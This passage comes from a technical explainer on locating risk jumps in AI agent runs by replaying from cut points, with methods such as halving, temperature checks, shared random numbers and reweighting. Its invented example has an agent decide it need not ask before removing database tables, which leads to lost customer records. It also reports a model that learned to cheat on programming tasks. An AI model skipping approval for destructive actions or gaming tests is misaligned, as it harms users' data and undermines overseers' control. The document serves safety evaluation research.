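Time is also part of the environment. OpenAI's agent service has an optional feature that regularly gives the model the current time. If researchers replay a March run in December with this feature on, the date jumps nine months between one message and the next unless they also simulate the clock. The service also now shortens long histories in the background while the agent keeps working, so the point at which the shorter version takes over, and therefore what stays in the agent's context, could vary between replays.

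Lin and colleagues assume that a given tool call always returns the same result, but some tools' results vary between identical calls. In the earlier example, the backup server is reachable half of the time, so reusing the result of one connection attempt for every branch would give a risk of 0.05 or 0.55 instead of 0.30. Each replay has to try the connection again, against a server that fails as often as the real one.

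## How to test whether a jump comes from the agent or from the settings

Three checks separate most real jumps from artifacts: repeating the measurement, splitting the run into smaller steps, and changing the temperature of the replays. Running them in this order saves compute, because a jump that fails an early check needs no further testing.

In an invented example, an agent has to speed up a company's slow database, and harm means losing customer records. The recorded run ended in harm. Both the run and its replays use the deployed temperature, T = 1. Researchers cut the run once per tool call and start 20 replays from each cut point. Across one turn, the number of harmful replays rises from 2 to 14, so the estimated risk rises from 0.10 to 0.70. In that turn, the agent wrote 30 sentences of reasoning and then a tool call requesting permission to change the database.

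### Repeating both ends

The researchers first run new replays from the cut points on either side of the jump. If the true risk were the same at both points, two sets of 20 replays would differ by at least 0.60 less than once in a thousand times, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole rise. Chance may still have exaggerated the rise, because the largest jump on a noisy curve tends to be larger than the true change. The new estimates should leave out the original replays, because the researchers used them to pick this jump.

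The researchers run 200 new replays from each side of the jump. Harm occurs in 20 of the replays from before the jump and 140 of those from after it. The rise is again 0.60, now with a standard error of 0.04. If the new estimates had been 0.38 and 0.42, there would have been no jump to explain, and the researchers could have stopped after these 400 replays.

Another 200 replays, starting from a cut between the reasoning and the call, also give a risk of 0.70, so the risk rose during the reasoning and not in the call or its result. To locate the rise more precisely, the researchers could cut at any of the 29 breaks between sentences in the reasoning.

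### Halving the interval

Cutting at all 29 places would take 5,800 replays. Halving the interval repeatedly can locate a single jump with five cuts, or 1,000 replays:

| New cut after sentence | Risk | Sentences that contain the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.11 | 16–30 |
| 22 | 0.69 | 16–22 |
| 18 | 0.10 | 19–22 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 19–20 |
| 19 | 0.70 | 19 |

Sentence 19 reads "There is no need to ask before removing the old tables." Almost all of the rise occurs within this sentence, so it is a sentence-level forking point. If the sentence has at most 32 tokens, five more cuts could be enough to find the responsible token.

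The replays from just before sentence 19 allow another check without new runs. Let q be the share of these replays in which the agent immediately decides not to ask. If 70 percent of the replays with that decision end in harm, the risk before the sentence must be at least 0.7q. That risk is 0.10, so q can be at most 0.14. If the researchers find the decision in half of the replays, something else must differ between the two sets. For example, they may have restored the database incorrectly for one of the cut points.

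The same jump could instead have been a gradual rise. Suppose cuts after sentences 7, 15 and 22 had given risks of 0.24, 0.41 and 0.55. The full sequence would then be 0.10, 0.24, 0.41, 0.55, 0.70, with no change larger than 0.17. The jump of 0.60 would have come from coarse cutting, and these three cuts, or 600 replays, would have been enough to show it.

Each of the four parts could still contain a smaller fork of about 0.15. To look for one, the researchers would have to search all four parts, which could take most of the 26 remaining cuts. If the risk rose evenly, each sentence would add 0.02, less than half the standard error of a difference between two sets of 200 replays. The researchers should therefore decide before they start how small a change they want to find.

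### Pivotal token search

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (December 2024) describes a search for pivotal tokens that applies this halving recursively. With a threshold of 0.2, the search would divide the slope in our example into four parts and stop.

An efficient version of the search stores the estimate for each cut point and reuses it for the segments on both sides. An estimate that is too high by chance therefore creates a false rise before that point and a false fall after it. According to the report, the search finds only pivotal tokens, but this is guaranteed only if the probabilities are exact. When the probabilities are estimated, researchers need to repeat the measurement on both sides of every token the search finds.

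Microsoft used the search to produce training data for its Phi-4 model. Each example pairs a token that raises the chance of success with one that lowers it at the same position. The researchers used only questions the model answered correctly 20 to 80 percent of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare on very easy or very hard ones. Often neither token was a mistake. In one algebra problem, the model could cross-multiply or multiply both sides by each denominator separately. Both methods are valid, so someone checking the solution for errors would have passed over this choice, but the model was more reliable when it cross-multiplied.

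Halving misses changes that cancel out. Suppose the risk in the database case had also risen to 0.55 at sentence 4, when the agent considered deleting some tables, and returned to 0.10 at sentence 9, when the agent noticed they had no backup. The risk at the cut after sentence 15 would still be about 0.10, so the search would skip the first 15 sentences.

A safer search starts with evenly spaced cuts, for example after sentences 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. The cut after sentence 5 would reveal the early rise, and the cut after sentence 10 would reveal the fall. Locating these two changes and the later jump would take at most nine more cuts. That makes at most 14 cuts, or 2,800 replays, about half as many as cutting after every sentence would take. The search would still miss a rise and fall within the same five sentences.

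### Repeating the jump at other temperatures

The third check repeats the replays on both sides of sentence 19 at temperatures slightly below and above the deployed T = 1, such as 0.7 and 1.3. With 200 replays per estimate, this takes 800 replays. The result at T = 1 remains the reference, and the other two show how much the jump would change if the researchers had the deployed temperature slightly wrong.

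Suppose the decision not to ask depends on one token, whose probability is 5 percent at T = 0.7, 12 percent at T = 1 and 18 percent at T = 1.3. If the risk after each choice stays the same, the jump is 0.64 at T = 0.7, 0.60 at T = 1 and 0.56 at T = 1.3. The agent's choice changes the risk at all three temperatures. Even if the jump shrank to 0.20 at T = 1.3, it would still be 0.60 in the deployed agent, which runs at T = 1.

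A jump that appears only under greedy decoding is not evidence of a similar jump for an agent that samples. For example, an agent might choose between two tokens with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, after which the risks at T = 1 are 0.40 and 0.50, respectively. If the recorded run contains the less likely token, the risk at T = 1 rises only from 0.445 to 0.50 when the agent writes it. Greedy replays from before the choice all take the more likely token. If those replays end harmlessly and the greedy replays from after the recorded token end in harm, the measured risk jumps from 0 to 1.

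Greedy replays can easily leave the recorded path, as the GPT-4o solution in the *Phi-4 Technical Report* shows. Microsoft ran 529 replays at T = 1 after every token. The token "negative" greatly improved the chance of success, but it had a probability of 0.31, and greedy decoding would have written "product", which had a probability of 0.66. A later token that lowered the chance of success had a probability of 0.12, and greedy decoding would have avoided it too.

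Greedy replays can also miss a risk. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests under greedy decoding, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent when they sampled 10,000 answers per request at T = 1. For many of these requests, the chance of a harmful answer may be as low as one in 10,000, which is too small to see on a risk curve.

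Outsiders have to skip this check for models whose vendors fix the temperature.

### Sharing random numbers between replays

Researchers can sometimes measure a jump more precisely without extra replays by using the same random numbers on both sides of it. One way to sample a token is to divide each token's score by T, add a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution to each result, and pick the token with the highest total. This method gives every token its usual probability. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) stores these random numbers and reuses them after changing the model's input.

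For two neighbouring prefixes, researchers would pair each replay from the first with a replay from the second that uses the same numbers. Let A and B be the outcomes of such a pair, 1 for harm and 0 for no harm. The variance of their difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

With independent random numbers, the covariance is zero. With shared numbers, it is positive if the two replays tend to end the same way, which makes the estimated difference in risk less noisy. For risks of 0.41 and 0.55 with 200 replays each, the standard error of the difference is 0.049 with independent numbers. If sharing numbers gives the paired outcomes a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 0.035, the same reduction as doubling the number of independent replays.

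In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025), Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues used this method to compare models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On standard tests, using shared random numbers led to the same conclusions with up to 75 percent fewer samples. They expect the largest savings when the models are similar, such as two versions of one model.

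Replays from neighbouring prefixes soon diverge, even though the model is the same and the texts differ by only one sentence. When a replay starts before sentence 19, the agent still has to write that sentence and may make it longer or shorter than the original. The random number used for a verb in one replay may then be used for a comma in the other. If the agents go on to call different tools, the replays may be only weakly correlated. The correlation could even become negative, which would make the difference noisier.

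The software also affects how closely paired replays match. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* found that agreement between paired draws falls sharply if the sampler sorts tokens by probability, because a token's position in the sorted list changes with the prefix. The rounding differences that make greedy decoding hard to repeat can also make paired replays diverge.

Sharing random numbers across cut points improves only the estimated difference in risk between them. Each risk estimate is as noisy as before, and if every cut point uses the same numbers, the whole curve can be too high or too low. Replays from the same cut point still need different random numbers.

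Reusing the random numbers of the recorded run answers a different question, which is what would have happened in that particular run if one action had been different. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* shows how misleading the answer can be, using an artificial agent that retrieves one of two documents and then makes a tool call. In 90 percent of runs the call follows the document, and in the others it does the opposite. The document and the call each contribute half of the outcome. In the opposite runs, changing the document also reverses the call, and the two effects cancel exactly, so the retrieval appears to have had no effect.

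### Reweighting replays from another temperature

A second way to save compute is to reuse replays from one temperature to estimate the risk at another. A replay that would have been twice as likely at the new temperature counts twice. Its weight is the product, over all tokens the agent wrote after the cut, of

probability at the new temperature / probability at the old temperature

Text from the tools doesn't affect the weight, as long as the tools respond to the same call in the same way. The estimated risk is the sum of the harmful replays' weights divided by the total number of replays.

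The trouble is that small differences multiply. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio has a standard deviation of 0.1 per token and the tokens are independent. Over 1,000 tokens, the variance of the logarithm of the weight is 1,000 × 0.1² = 10. A few replays then have enormous weights and the rest hardly count. The effective share of the sample is

(average weight)² / average squared weight

If the logarithms are roughly normally distributed, this share equals exp(−10), or about 0.005 percent. About 22,000 reweighted replays would then provide as much information as one replay at the new temperature. With 100 tokens, the share would still be exp(−1), or 37 percent.

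A modest change in temperature can produce a standard deviation of 0.1. For a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.9 gives a standard deviation of 0.07, and lowering it to 0.7 gives 0.28. Choices where one token is nearly certain contribute much less. Reweighting could therefore work for small changes in temperature near the end of a run, when the agent has little left to write. It can't recover tokens that top-p or top-k removed from the original replays, and it requires token probabilities, which researchers may not have for a closed model.

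*Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) explains that training methods often avoid the long product by correcting each token separately. This makes the calculation more stable, but it is an approximation, so it would not give the correct risk even with unlimited replays.

### What studies of rare failures found

Several studies in 2026 estimated rare failures by sampling from an altered model that fails more often, then reweighting the results to match the original model. The altered model plays the same role as the other temperature.

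Angell and colleagues made models less likely to refuse by changing their internal activations. Their estimates needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match those from ordinary sampling. This worked partly because they could use the altered model for only the first tokens and then switch to the original. Every later ratio is then 1, so only the ratios for the first tokens affect the product. They tested single answers from models that do not reason first, and those answers are much shorter than an agent's run.

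In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained the altered model to make the event more common while keeping the sample weights even. For events with a probability below one in 10 million, such as a certain word appearing in a text of at most 50 tokens, this took on average over 800 times less compute than ordinary sampling. They also warn that a large effective sample size can mislead, because it doesn't fall when the altered model never produces some of the ways in which the original fails.

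EleutherAI, a research group, ran into this problem while training a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks. To estimate how often the model would cheat, the group started its reasoning with text about cheating and corrected for how unlikely that text was. Early in training, the estimates were too low by a factor of about 300 to 100,000. At the first measurement, the estimated rate was 3 in a billion and the measured rate was 2.9 in 10,000. The model mostly cheated after ordinary reasoning that didn't mention cheating, and the estimates missed those cases. The trend in the estimates did predict which kinds of cheating would become common, but the test was easy because it mainly compared a model trained to cheat with models that weren't.

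Another method, from *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), avoids the ratios by sampling only from the original model. It moves compute towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to lead to harm. At regular intervals, the program groups unfinished answers by this apparent likelihood. It then copies some answers in small groups and drops some in large ones, adjusting their weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimate is correct on average however the program forms the groups.

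Liu and colleagues compared this method with two reweighting methods on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 samples. Angell and colleagues' method had errors of 31 to 129 percent, and Liu and colleagues' own method had errors of 14 to 26 percent. For both methods, the effective number of harmful samples was only about one to six. For a request with a true risk of 2.6 percent, 1,024 ordinary samples would contain about 27 harmful answers, so neither method had an obvious advantage over ordinary sampling. These methods are more useful when harm is too rare to appear in an ordinary sample.

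In the database case, harm is common on both sides of the jump and each replay may contain thousands of tokens, so running new replays at each temperature is the better choice.

### What to report with a risk curve

A published curve should come with enough detail for others to repeat these checks. For the database case, the description could look like this:

| Setting | Database case |
|---|---|
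| Agent | model version, reasoning effort, system prompt and tools |
| Recorded run | sampled at T = 1, chosen because it ended in harm |
| Replays | T = 1 without top-p or top-k, jump repeated at T = 0.7 and 1.3 |
| Cut points | one per tool call, then halving between sentences |
| Number of replays | 20 per original cut point, 200 new ones at both ends of the jump and at each added cut |
| Limit | 100 tool calls per replay, unfinished replays counted separately |
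| Environment | restored copy of the database, every tool call executed again |
| Harm | any customer record missing at the end, checked by a program |
| Jump | change of at least 0.2, fixed before the search |
| Processing | no smoothing, independent random numbers |

Counts of harmful and total replays are more useful than percentages, because a risk of 10% could mean 2 out of 20 or 20 out of 200. The description should also specify what the total covers, since Bigelow and colleagues count replays per likely next token and most other researchers count them per cut point.

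For each jump, researchers should report how often the agent acted differently from the recorded run when replayed from just before the jump. If the agent takes the same action every time, resampling that action can't change the outcome, even if the action is essential to the harm. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* describes a zero effect in this situation as a missing measurement, not as evidence that the action had no influence.

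Which action appears decisive also depends on the method used to find it. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* compared two methods in 60 runs of the artificial agent. Shah's rule, which looks for the last point where a replay can still change the outcome, selected the tool call in every run. The other method, which changes one action and keeps the run's other random numbers the same, selected the document retrieval in 52 runs. The paper therefore proposes that companies record both the method and the random numbers. This proposal was written with the EU's AI Act in mind. The Act's logging rules for high-risk systems apply from December 2, 2027.
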